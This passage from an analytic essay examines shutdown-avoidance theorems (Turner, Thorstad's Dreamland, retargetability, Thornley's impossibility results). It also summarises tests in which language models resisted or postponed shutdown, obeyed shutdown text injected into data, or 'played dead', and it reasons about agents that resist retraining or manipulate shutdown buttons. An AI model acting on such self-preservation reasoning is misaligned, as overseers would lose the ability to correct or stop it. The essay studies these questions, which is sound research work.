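where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two draws. This is lower than $\tfrac14$ because a mean of two draws is rarely close to 1, and shutdown has to beat the best of three rooms. With $m$ conditions in rotation, the probability is $\frac{m+1}{8m}$, which falls toward $\tfrac18$ as $m$ grows. The calculation is the same if the building settles permanently into one of the $m$ conditions at random after the agent goes off.

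The drop to $\tfrac3{16}$ depends on the agent being able to hold conditions steady while it is on. If each room also alternated between warm and cold, every option would be a mean of two draws, and by symmetry shutdown would be best with probability $\tfrac14$ again. So adding detail to the world after shutdown lowers this probability only if the agent could control that detail by staying on.

The theorems no longer cover this version. The off state is not a 1-cycle, so Corollary 6.14 does not apply. Theorem 6.13 needs a relabelling that turns the alternating future into one of the rooms, and no such relabelling exists. A modified exchange argument still works for two conditions. Whenever shutdown is strictly best, the larger of the two off rewards is higher than every room's reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of room A, B or C gives three reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown.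 Each of these can come from at most two of the original reward functions, since its highest room reward came from either $\varnothing_1$ or $\varnothing_2$. Every orbit therefore has at least three members that favor avoiding shutdown for every two that favor allowing it.

With four off conditions, the claim about every orbit fails. The example now has nine states, so a reward function that gives one state reward 1 and the rest 0 has an orbit of nine members. Shutdown is better in the four members that reward an off condition. Because that condition recurs, the agent earns $\tfrac14$ per step by being off, and it earns nothing in any room. Staying on is better in the three members that reward a room, and the other two are ties. Shutdown is therefore better for more of the orbit, although it is best for only about 16% of uniform random reward functions.

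In the theorems, an agent's options are its possible futures, and a single future can include many states. An agent that is off in a busy city has one future, however many states the city passes through, because other people's actions belong to the transition function. The agent would have more options if it could choose what kind of world to leave behind. If it could leave the lights permanently on or off before shutting down, there would be two shutdown futures and three rooms, and with independent rewards one of the shutdown futures would be best with probability $\tfrac25$.

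### Dreamland

Thorstad takes the idea of several shutdown futures much further by replacing the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. The states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, he argues, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there.

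In the running example, let Dreamland have $k$ states, and assume that the agent can also stay in any of them. There are then $k+3$ places to settle, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent enters Dreamland with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+3}.$$

This is $\tfrac14$ for one state, $\tfrac12$ for three and $\tfrac9{10}$ for 27. Nothing about the rooms has changed.

The theorems support Dreamland more strongly than they support avoiding shutdown. With a plain off state, the running example didn't satisfy the definition of "most" at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. With four dream states, Proposition 6.9, which holds at every discount rate, applies in Dreamland's favor. The agent enters at one dream state, spends a step there and settles in one of the other three, which exactly matches a step in the hub followed by a room. The agent could also settle in the state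 where it entered, which gives Dreamland an extra future.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat isn't durable, because designers could easily fix it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If the agent values a large network of states much as it would value a single one, we can infer little from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

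In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner accepts a version of the first horn. He agrees that if the game-over screen after the red ghost catches Pac-Man were really five googolplex different terminal states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would give them so many choices. But he denies that it is. The way the designers encode the agent's observations and actions, together with the workings of the task, determines the MDP, so the number of game-over states is a question of fact about the agent's encoding.

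The conclusion about Dreamland doesn't show that Dreamland solves the shutdown problem. An agent that values a dream state above all three rooms will want to go there whether or not anybody has asked it to stop. With 27 dream states, nine agents in ten would leave their work at the first opportunity, and one in ten would still avoid Dreamland. Dreamland would also have to be a place that a capable agent can't leave, which is a separate containment problem. An agent in Dreamland is still running, and if it could choose between staying there and being off for good, the off state would be best with probability only $\tfrac1{28}$.

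These points show that Dreamland doesn't produce a useful agent that shuts down on request. They are weaker objections if the aim is only to prevent a catastrophe, since an agent that counts sheep forever does no harm. If real agents' goals varied over dream states as freely as the model assumes, Thorstad's fix would work most of the time. That assumption about goals is the weak point, and it is also the subject of the second horn.

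### When do two outcomes count as one?

Turner's argument about encodings shows that if two supposed states produce the same observations, the agent has one state, however many states we call it. Differences that the agent can observe are harder to dismiss. A reward function can assign different numbers to a sheep counter that reads 3 and one that reads 4, because they are different observations. This doesn't show whether any goal that a real agent might have would do so.

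One of Turner's critics, whom he quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the blog's content is part of the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the critic concludes that all states then have equal power. A small version of this problem arises in the running example if the agent can still take any of three actions when it is off, and a log records which one it took at its second step. The log adds no states for an agent in the hub, whose action already determines the room, but it splits the single off state into three. Shutdown is then best with probability $\tfrac12$, although nothing that a designer would care about has changed. Letting reward depend on whole histories of actions and observations has a similar effect in deterministic environments where every state offers the same number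 of actions, since every first action then leads to equally many histories. Letting reward depend on histories of observations alone can instead make the tendency to avoid shutdown much stronger than in an MDP.

The best reply to the second horn is that outcomes should count separately only to the extent that an agent's goals are likely to tell them apart. Suppose that with probability $q$ a goal gives every dream state the same reward, and otherwise it gives each one an independent reward. The agent then enters Dreamland with probability

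$$\frac q4+(1-q)\,\frac{k}{k+3}.$$

With 27 dream states, this probability falls below one half when $q$ exceeds about 0.62. Even with infinitely many, it is below one half when $q$ exceeds $\tfrac23$. So one can believe that agents would usually avoid Dreamland without believing that all goals treat its states alike.

The same rule must apply to the rooms. If A, B and C are three seats in one lounge, and every plausible goal values them equally, they count once. Avoiding shutdown is then best with probability $\tfrac12$, not $\tfrac34$. The original figure is reasonable only if the rooms differ in ways that affect how well most goals are met, for example if one has coffee and another has a patient. It seems plausible that most of the things an AI system could do instead of shutting down differ in such ways, but much less plausible that states differing only in how many sheep the system has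 counted do.

This reply depends on a number such as $q$, which has to come from knowledge of how agents get their goals. The theorem can't supply it, because rearrangements in an orbit that assign high value to one dream state and low value to the next count as much as any others. Thorstad similarly concludes from Dreamland that technical assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major role in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed. He is right that counting states can't by itself show that an agent will resist shutdown. But Dreamland doesn't show that agents would accept shutdown either, because his argument for entering Dreamland also relies on counting states.

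### Pauses, restarts and retraining

People often switch a system off intending to switch it on again, and such a shutdown is not an absorbing state. Under average reward, the effect on the running example depends on what happens after the shutdown. In the table, every state has an independent uniform reward, and a restarted agent begins in the hub.

| What happens if the agent allows shutdown | Allowing is strictly better | Tie | Avoiding is strictly better |
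|---|---|---|---|
| It stays off forever | $\tfrac14$ | 0 | $\tfrac34$ |
| It restarts after a fixed time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The operators decide once, at random, whether to restart it or leave it off | $\tfrac14$ | 0 | $\tfrac34$ |
| At every step there is some fixed chance of a restart | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It can switch itself back on whenever it likes | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac34$ | 0 |
| It restarts without access to room C | 0 | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ |
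| The operators retrain it to go to room A | 0 | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ |

An agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent to a pause of fixed length, because the pause doesn't change its long-run average. It is also indifferent to shutdown if there is some chance of a restart at every step, since it will almost certainly be running again eventually. But if the operators decide only once, at random, whether to restart it, any agent that prefers a room to being off will avoid shutdown, even if the probability of a restart is 0.99. For the same reason, it would rather break the button than rely on persuasion that nearly always works.

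With a discount rate below 1, an agent does care about a pause. Let the pause last $d$ steps. Write $W$ for the discounted value of avoiding shutdown and $P$ for the value of staying off forever, leaving out the reward at the start in both cases. The agent that allows the pause collects the first $d$ steps of $P$ and then everything in $W$, delayed by $d$ steps, so its total is $(1-\gamma^d)P+\gamma^dW$. By avoiding the pause, it gains

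$$W-\big[(1-\gamma^d)P+\gamma^dW\big]=(1-\gamma^d)(W-P).$$

The factor $1-\gamma^d$ is positive at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the agents that would avoid a pause of any length are exactly those that would avoid permanent shutdown. They gain less by avoiding a pause, though. Under the reward function that gives 2 to the off state and 3 to room B, at $\gamma=0.9$, avoiding permanent shutdown has a value of 24.3 and accepting it has a value of 18, a gain of 6.3. Avoiding a one-step pause gains 0.63, and avoiding a ten-step pause gains about 4.1.

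This matters if avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward. An agent that would lose 1 unit of discounted reward by disabling the button would disable it to prevent a permanent shutdown or a ten-step pause, but not a one-step pause. Operators who can credibly promise short pauses therefore face less resistance, even from agents whose goals they don't know. The promise also has to cover the agent's options after the pause, because the calculation assumes that the agent returns to the same hub with the same rooms available.

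If the agent restarts with fewer options, it can again have a reason to avoid shutdown, even under average reward. If the operators lock room C during the pause, the agent is worse off only if C was its best room, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, allowing and avoiding shutdown are equally good.

Retraining can be worse for the agent's current goal than a restart with one room locked, even though the machine runs again afterwards. If the operators replace that goal with one that sends the agent to room A, allowing the retraining leads only to room A, while avoiding it leaves all three rooms open. Judged by its old goal, the agent never does better by allowing the retraining, and it does worse whenever its best room is B or C.

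If the retrained system might instead end up in any of the three rooms with equal probability, allowing the retraining is worth the mean of the three rewards. That is less than the highest reward unless all three are equal, so avoiding retraining is strictly better for practically every reward function. Bostrom expected agents to protect both their goals and their survival. In this example the tendency to protect the goal is stronger, because being off is optimal for a quarter of random reward functions and allowing retraining is optimal for almost none.

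## Trained and imperfect agents

Corollary 6.14 concerns agents that act optimally for their goal. Real agents learn their behavior in training, usually fall short of the optimal policy, and may pursue something other than the reward their designers chose. There have been several attempts to extend the shutdown-avoidance result to such agents, each replacing optimality with a different assumption.

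### Decision rules that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up to the original theorems, replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. They describe an agent by a rule that takes in a parameter $\theta$, such as a list of rewards, and returns the probability $p(X\mid\theta)$ that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$. Let $K$ contain only shutdown, and let $L$ contain the other outcomes. The rule is retargetable from $K$ to $L$ if a single rearrangement $\phi$ reverses every preference for shutdown:

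$$p(K\mid\theta)>p(L\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ p(K\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(L\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

One such rearrangement is enough for the "at least as many" result in every orbit. If there are $n$ of them, and no two ever lead to the same parameter, then each parameter that favors shutdown has $n$ partners that favor something else, and no partner is counted twice. So every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favor $L$ as favor $K$. In the running example, the off state can trade rewards with room A, B or C, so $n=3$, which matches the 540 to 180 found earlier. This answers the question Turner and colleagues had left open, since a million suitable swaps guarantee a ratio of at least a million to one.

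Turner and Tadepalli simplify the original paper's Pac-Man example, in which the game could end in thousands of configurations, to three final outcomes: death from the nearby ghost, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit in four, because there are two fruits and one death. If death by this ghost had two distinguishable screens, the split would be even, for the same reason that a large enough Dreamland attracts most agents.

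*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves the $n$ to 1 result in its appendix for a range of decision rules, provided that $L$ contains $n$ copies of $K$ and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. The table shows the probability that the agent allows shutdown under some of these rules in the running example, with the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 assigned to the off state and the three rooms.

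| Rule | Off state has 3 | Off state has 2 | Off state has 1 | Off state has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann: pick with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Draw two options at random, keep the better | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Satisfice: pick at random among rewards of at least 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
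| Pick at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row averages $\tfrac14$ because a rule that responds only to the rewards treats the four outcomes alike, so each outcome gets the same share over all rearrangements. Theorem A.13 in the appendix generalizes this to rules that depend only on the options' expected utilities. Optimality affects only how the $\tfrac14$ average is distributed across reward functions.

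The result can mean little for an imperfect agent. For example, an agent that picks at random is three times as likely to end up in a room as to be off, under every reward function, yet it has no reason to avoid shutdown.

A rule that always picks shutdown is not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable agents among the cases their results don't cover. An agent that pursues its goals but stops whenever someone asks, whatever those goals are, would also be non-retargetable. Designers want this kind of agent, and because the theorem doesn't cover it, the theorem can't show that it is impossible or even hard to build. It shows only that such an agent's response to the request can't depend on its rewards in the way the theorem assumes.

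What the agent can be retargeted toward also matters. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a version in which the agent dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards attach to the five actions, most rearrangements of the rewards favor one of the other four, and the agent dies. If rewards attach to what the agent can reach later, most rearrangements favor climbing down. The tendency to survive therefore depends on training that makes the agent respond to distant outcomes.

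Training can also be too weak to be retargetable. DQN, a DeepMind algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the game's first room under any of the rewards considered, so switching between them can't redirect it to another room. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly explained that agents did not resist shutdown because they could not yet learn such complex sequences of actions. They speculated that better training methods would be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones would therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. This is plausible for methods that can train an agent to do almost any task, but their argument for the game is only partly formal, and they offer no proof for the training of large models.

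### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár still assume an optimal agent but use training to narrow down its possible goals. They call a reward function training-compatible if the agent's action in every state it visited during training was optimal under that function. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both training-compatible. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

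The trained agent then meets a shutdown choice in a state it has never seen. One action leads with certainty to a terminal state, and the others lead elsewhere. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, drawn at random from the training-compatible ones, with all of them equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
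- The discount rate is high enough for the agent to collect more than one discounted visit to some recurrent state, meaning a state to which it can be sure of returning.

The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once, on arrival. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least $V$ times the recurrent state's reward, and therefore larger than it. If we swap the two rewards, the agent receives the larger one $V$ times in the recurrent state but the smaller one only once at shutdown, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Applying this swap to each of $n$ such states gives the share of $\frac{n}{n+1}$ mentioned earlier, which is a lower bound, ignoring ties.

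In the running example, a room gives the agent $V=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ discounted visits. This exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ is above $\tfrac12$, so the bound of $\tfrac34$ holds at every such discount rate. In Turner and colleagues' model, no discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 made avoiding shutdown win in every orbit. The results differ because here the agent receives the off state's reward only once and rewards cannot be negative. These conditions also make the bound very loose for some distributions. At $\gamma=0.9$, the off state's reward must exceed the hub's reward plus nine times the best room's for shutdown to be optimal. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this happens for only 1 in 14,580 reward functions.

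The proof also needs every swapped reward function to remain training-compatible. This holds if the agent could not have reached the new states during training, for instance because the designers move it to another building afterwards. Krakovna and Kramár instead argue that it holds because the swap only moves rewards among states the agent never visited, but the agent might have been able to reach those states. If a door in the training building led to the three rooms and the agent never used it, a goal that puts a huge reward in room A would make ignoring the door a mistake, so it wouldn't fit the training. Their assumptions allow this case because they rule out a way back from the new state to the training states but not a way there.

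Thorstad objects to drawing the goal uniformly at random, much as he objected to giving all rearrangements equal weight. He also argues that current systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new situations. Similarly, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one.

He is right, and the CoinRun result supports his point. The agent there learned a wrong goal, but one defined by a feature of the level rather than an arbitrary location. If goals attach to features, the share of reward rearrangements that favor avoiding shutdown matters less than which few features fit the training equally well. An agent that wants to finish its task and an agent that wants to do what its operator last asked behave identically until someone interrupts a task. Which of the two training produces is a serious question,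 but we can't answer it by swapping rewards. Thorstad grants a related worry, that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and thinks adding more would improve safety.

### Rewarding steps toward shutdown

A learned goal can lead an agent to stay on even when the people training it want it to shut down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions learned from human choices. People often choose a state for what they expect to follow from it, so a learning method can mistake a useful step for something good in itself. Write $r$ for the true reward and $V_*$ for the value of each state, which counts the reward expected later. The learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, up to scaling and adding a constant,

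$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*.$$

Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0, where each attempt to move to a middle state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. The middle state has reward −1, and the agent can stay there or go on to a goal state, which has a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=20$, going round this loop earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the loop earns about 0.21 per step and staying in the middle state earns 1, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Theorem 1 proves that any fixed degree of conflation has this effect here once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

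The argument about shutdown is informal. If the human wants the agent to shut down, a learned reward may also reward the steps toward shutdown, since they are useful. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting that reward. For example, suppose the learned reward gives 1 once for shutting down and 0.05 for every step the agent spends beside the off switch. At $\gamma=0.99$, waiting there forever is worth 5, and shutting down after one step is worth 1.04. The agent prefers to wait at any discount rate above 0.95.

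This calculation assumes that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the off state gave a reward of 1 at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, shutting down would be worth about 99. Marklund and colleagues therefore require a high-reward state that the agent can't revisit often. They report no experiment on shutdown, but they cite a close parallel from *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. This reason for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on how many options shutdown removes, and it can arise from a single goal that the designers intended to favor shutdown.

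### Agents that already shut down

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so after a small change to that environment. They represent shutdown by a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave.

The first case concerns an agent that is nearly optimal, rather than optimal, for a known reward function. Suppose that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches one in fewer than $N+1$ steps on average, as long as it does not "play dead". A bisimulation metric measures similarity, and two environments are close under it when their rewards and transitions are alike.

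In the running example, an optimal agent with $\gamma=0.9$ allows shutdown when the reward function gives 3 to the off state and 2 to room B. Room B's reward would have to rise above 3.33 for the agent to avoid shutdown, so slightly wrong estimates of the rewards don't change its choice.

An agent plays dead when it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe state but isn't one. Suppose the building has a standby mode that also gives a reward of 3 per step and is identical to the off state except that one action has a one-in-a-million chance of waking the agent. Entering standby is then worth as much as shutting down, so an optimal agent may choose it and never shut down. Gunter and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes of this kind can break the guarantee.

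Their second case covers language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and needs no reward function. The states are numerical encodings of the text the model receives, the actions are the pieces of text it can produce, and the policy is the model itself. They assume a limit on how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes slightly, rather than assuming the policy is optimal. From this limit they bound how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as deployment becomes less like testing.

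This is the right kind of guarantee, but it has two limits. First, an agent that stalls or interferes with the button still counts as safe if it shuts down later, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. The designer can define the safe states more strictly, for example by requiring shutdown within five minutes. Second, a bound on the rate of change is useful only if the rate is low. In tests on language models, a few sentences in the prompt have changed behavior almost completely.

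### Shutdown tests on language models

In a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, thirteen models solved a series of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

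An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over its current task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Thorstad points out that the persistent resistance comes largely from one model, and that the results for the other twelve might well count against widespread resistance.

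In the 2025 Google DeepMind investigation *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether the resistance to shutdown came from a drive to survive or from unclear instructions. They rebuilt an earlier version of the test, published by the research group Palisade, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times per condition. They counted anything other than immediately running the command that triggers shutdown as a failure, even an attempt to submit answers early.

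| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, over 500 runs each. Gemini's recorded reasoning mentioned needing to complete its primary task or save its progress. In a third of the failures without advance warning, it also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording is robust, and it found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in the same environment.

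In the comments on the post, one reader argued that instructions can suppress resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the investigators answered that the evidence fits a narrow version of that reasoning, in which a model continues because shutdown would interrupt its current task, and doesn't establish a general tendency to stay on. The reader saw no important difference between the two. The reader has a point when the comparison is with the theorems, because Russell's coffee robot has no survival drive either and avoids being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee. The control condition fits this too, since a robot that has already delivered the coffee loses nothing by being switched off. But the investigators are right that one task with an ambiguous priority can't show how a model would act across many tasks.

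*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tests later models more broadly by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. It uses 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations with developers). Six kinds of request, ten points of interruption and seven models brought the total to 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

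Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 1.1% in every collection. Some failures, including 61% of those on SWE-chat, came after the check had confirmed the request. In one such case, Kimi K3 postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

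The researchers had earlier run the same six requests without giving the agents a way to check them. In that run, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5% of cases on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 in 23.0%, whereas Fable 5 never failed when it could check. Doubt about who was asking clearly matters, but it can't explain every failure. Biyani and colleagues also hid a shutdown request in data that the agent was reading, which the agent should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate on genuine requests partly because it tends to obey any text that looks like an order.

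Among the failures with a signature check available, the model's most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), while in 22.0% it said it was putting the task first. On SWE-bench, it gave no reason in about half. A second model assigned these labels, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of motive. Many of the failures the test records are milder than disabling an off switch, because it also counts postponement. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

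### Rates of resistance and shares of goals

No rate of this kind can refute the theorems, because an agent's behavior doesn't change a count of reward functions. In the running example, 540 of the 720 rearrangements would favor a room even if every language model shut down on request. A rate of 95% can't confirm the theorems either. A model that keeps working on math problems because it was asked to solve them is one agent with one goal, and Russell's coffee argument already explains its behavior.

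The percentages also have different denominators. The theorems concern the share of goals for which an optimal agent avoids shutdown. Ties aside, an optimal agent with a given goal either always avoids shutdown or never does. The tests report the share of runs in which a few models avoided shutdown under particular prompts. Those models aren't random draws from an orbit, since their developers trained all of them to follow instructions and complete tasks.

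Treating Qwen's rates on Terminal-Bench as shares of goals gives contradictory results. Earlier, $w$ stood for how much likelier designers are to produce a given rearrangement that favors shutdown than a given one that favors a room. If the rates were shares of goals in the running example, $w$ would be about 23 when the model can check a signature and about 3 when it can't. But the same training produced the model in both cases, and only the situation and what the model could learn about it changed.

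The tests give some evidence about which goals training produces, a question the theorems leave open. They suggest that, in ordinary tasks, most current models usually comply with a clear and verifiable shutdown request even if it means leaving the task unfinished. That favors Thorstad's view that designers' choices matter more than the number of rearrangements, at least for these systems and at these stakes.

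Testing how the theorems apply to training would take a different experiment. Researchers could train many agents in one environment, each on a different rearrangement of the same rewards, and count how many avoid the off state. In the running example, with six different rewards and a discount rate close enough to 1, three quarters of the agents would avoid it if training were perfect. A different figure would show how far the training method departs from optimality or favors some outcomes over others. It would not show which of the 720 reward functions a designer is likely to choose.

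## Impossibility theorems built on axioms of rational preference

None of the 720 ways to arrange six rewards produces an agent that works until someone asks it to stop and then stops. Soares and colleagues tried to build such an agent in 2015 by giving it two goals, one for normal work and one that takes over when someone presses a shutdown button. Their attempts failed, and Thornley later traced much of the difficulty to a few conditions that look harmless.

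### One goal before the press, another after

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts once, learns whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function, $U_N$, scores outcomes for normal work, and another, $U_S$, scores shutting down. The combined function $U$ equals $U_N$ if nobody pressed the button and $U_S$ if somebody did. An agent maximizing $U$ should solve the shutdown problem, with $U_N$ as its goal for normal work, and build only agents that also obey the button.

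We can add a button to the running example. If the programmers press it at the start, the agent goes to the off state. Otherwise the agent goes on to the hub and picks its best room, B, which is worth 3 per step. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but either reduces what it earns in the room by 0.3. The designers have to choose a score $c$ for being off.

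| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | $1.5+0.5c$ |
| Tries to prevent a press | 0.1 | $2.43+0.1c$ |
| Tries to cause a press | 0.9 | $0.27+0.9c$ |

The agent leaves the button alone only if $c$ is between 2.325 and 3.075. It sacrifices some normal work to prevent a press when $c=2$, and to cause one when $c=4$. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if an action lowers the chance of a press but hinders normal work, a low enough $c$ makes the agent choose it, and if an action raises that chance, a high enough $c$ does the same.

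The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If the loss is 0.03 instead of 0.3, the range runs only from about 2.93 to 3.01, and if there is no loss, only $c=3$ works. Soares and colleagues propose exactly this value, the most the agent could get from normal work. But the right value changes with the agent's prospects. If room B turns out to be worth 4, an agent with $c=3$ will accept a loss to prevent a press.

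Setting $c$ too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because an agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it might deliberately do harm until the programmers press it.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

One remedy is to let the score for shutdown follow the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapt a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, which adds a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

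$$f(a_1)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

With the correction, the agent expects the same value after a press as it would have without one. In the running example, the off state is worth 2, so the correction is 1 while the best room is worth 3, and 2 if that room turns out to be worth 4. The agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after one, because the correction doesn't depend on what it does after the press.

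Substituting the correction into the expected utility shows what the agent is really maximizing:

$$\mathbb E[U;a_1]=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].$$

Until it sees the button, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press it. This has two bad consequences.

Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. Machines that keep running after a press would score terribly under $U_S$, but the correction fully offsets this. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, although it still gives the agent incentives to act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

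The agent also has a reason to press the button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads is then the only outcome without a press, so building the arm is worth 10.

Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem seems to them central to the method of compensation. They think it possible that no simple combination of this form works, though their proofs cover only the constructions above. It is also unclear what $U_S$ should reward. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by dropping everything at once, but dismantling the building might require it to keep running for days.

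### Shutdown-influencing states

Thornley's agent ranks lotteries and doesn't need a utility function. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. The agent weakly prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$. If it also weakly prefers $Y$ to $X$, it is indifferent between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap. An agent that strictly prefers one available action to another reliably avoids the less preferred one.

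In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three actions:

- Leave: the agent leaves the button alone, and the chance of a press is $g$.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop a press, and the chance falls to $f<g$.
- Press: the agent tries to bring one about, and the chance rises to $h>g$. (Thornley calls this action Cause.)

The actions change only these probabilities, so the 0.3 penalty for interference in the running example must be removed. The start then becomes a shutdown-influencing state with $f=0.1$, $g=0.5$ and $h=0.9$.

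Thornley's first theorem has six assumptions. The table uses Thorstad's names for two of them, menu-independence and monotonicity, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence and Better Chances.

| Assumption | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence | The ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. | An agent that prefers room B to being off still does so if room C opens. |
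| Transitivity | Weak preferences form chains. | If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and A at least as high as being off, it ranks B at least as high as being off. |
| Monotonicity | The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting $X$ rather than $Y$. | An agent that prefers B to being off prefers a 90% chance of B, and otherwise off, to a 50% chance. |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good options makes no difference. | If A and C are equally good, then 10% A, 40% C and 50% B is as good as 30% A, 20% C and 50% B. |
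| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly. | It predicts that it would pick B from the hub, so it treats Leave as an even chance of B or off. |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button. | Reaching B after Prevent is exactly as good as reaching B after Leave. |

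### Why the agent interferes

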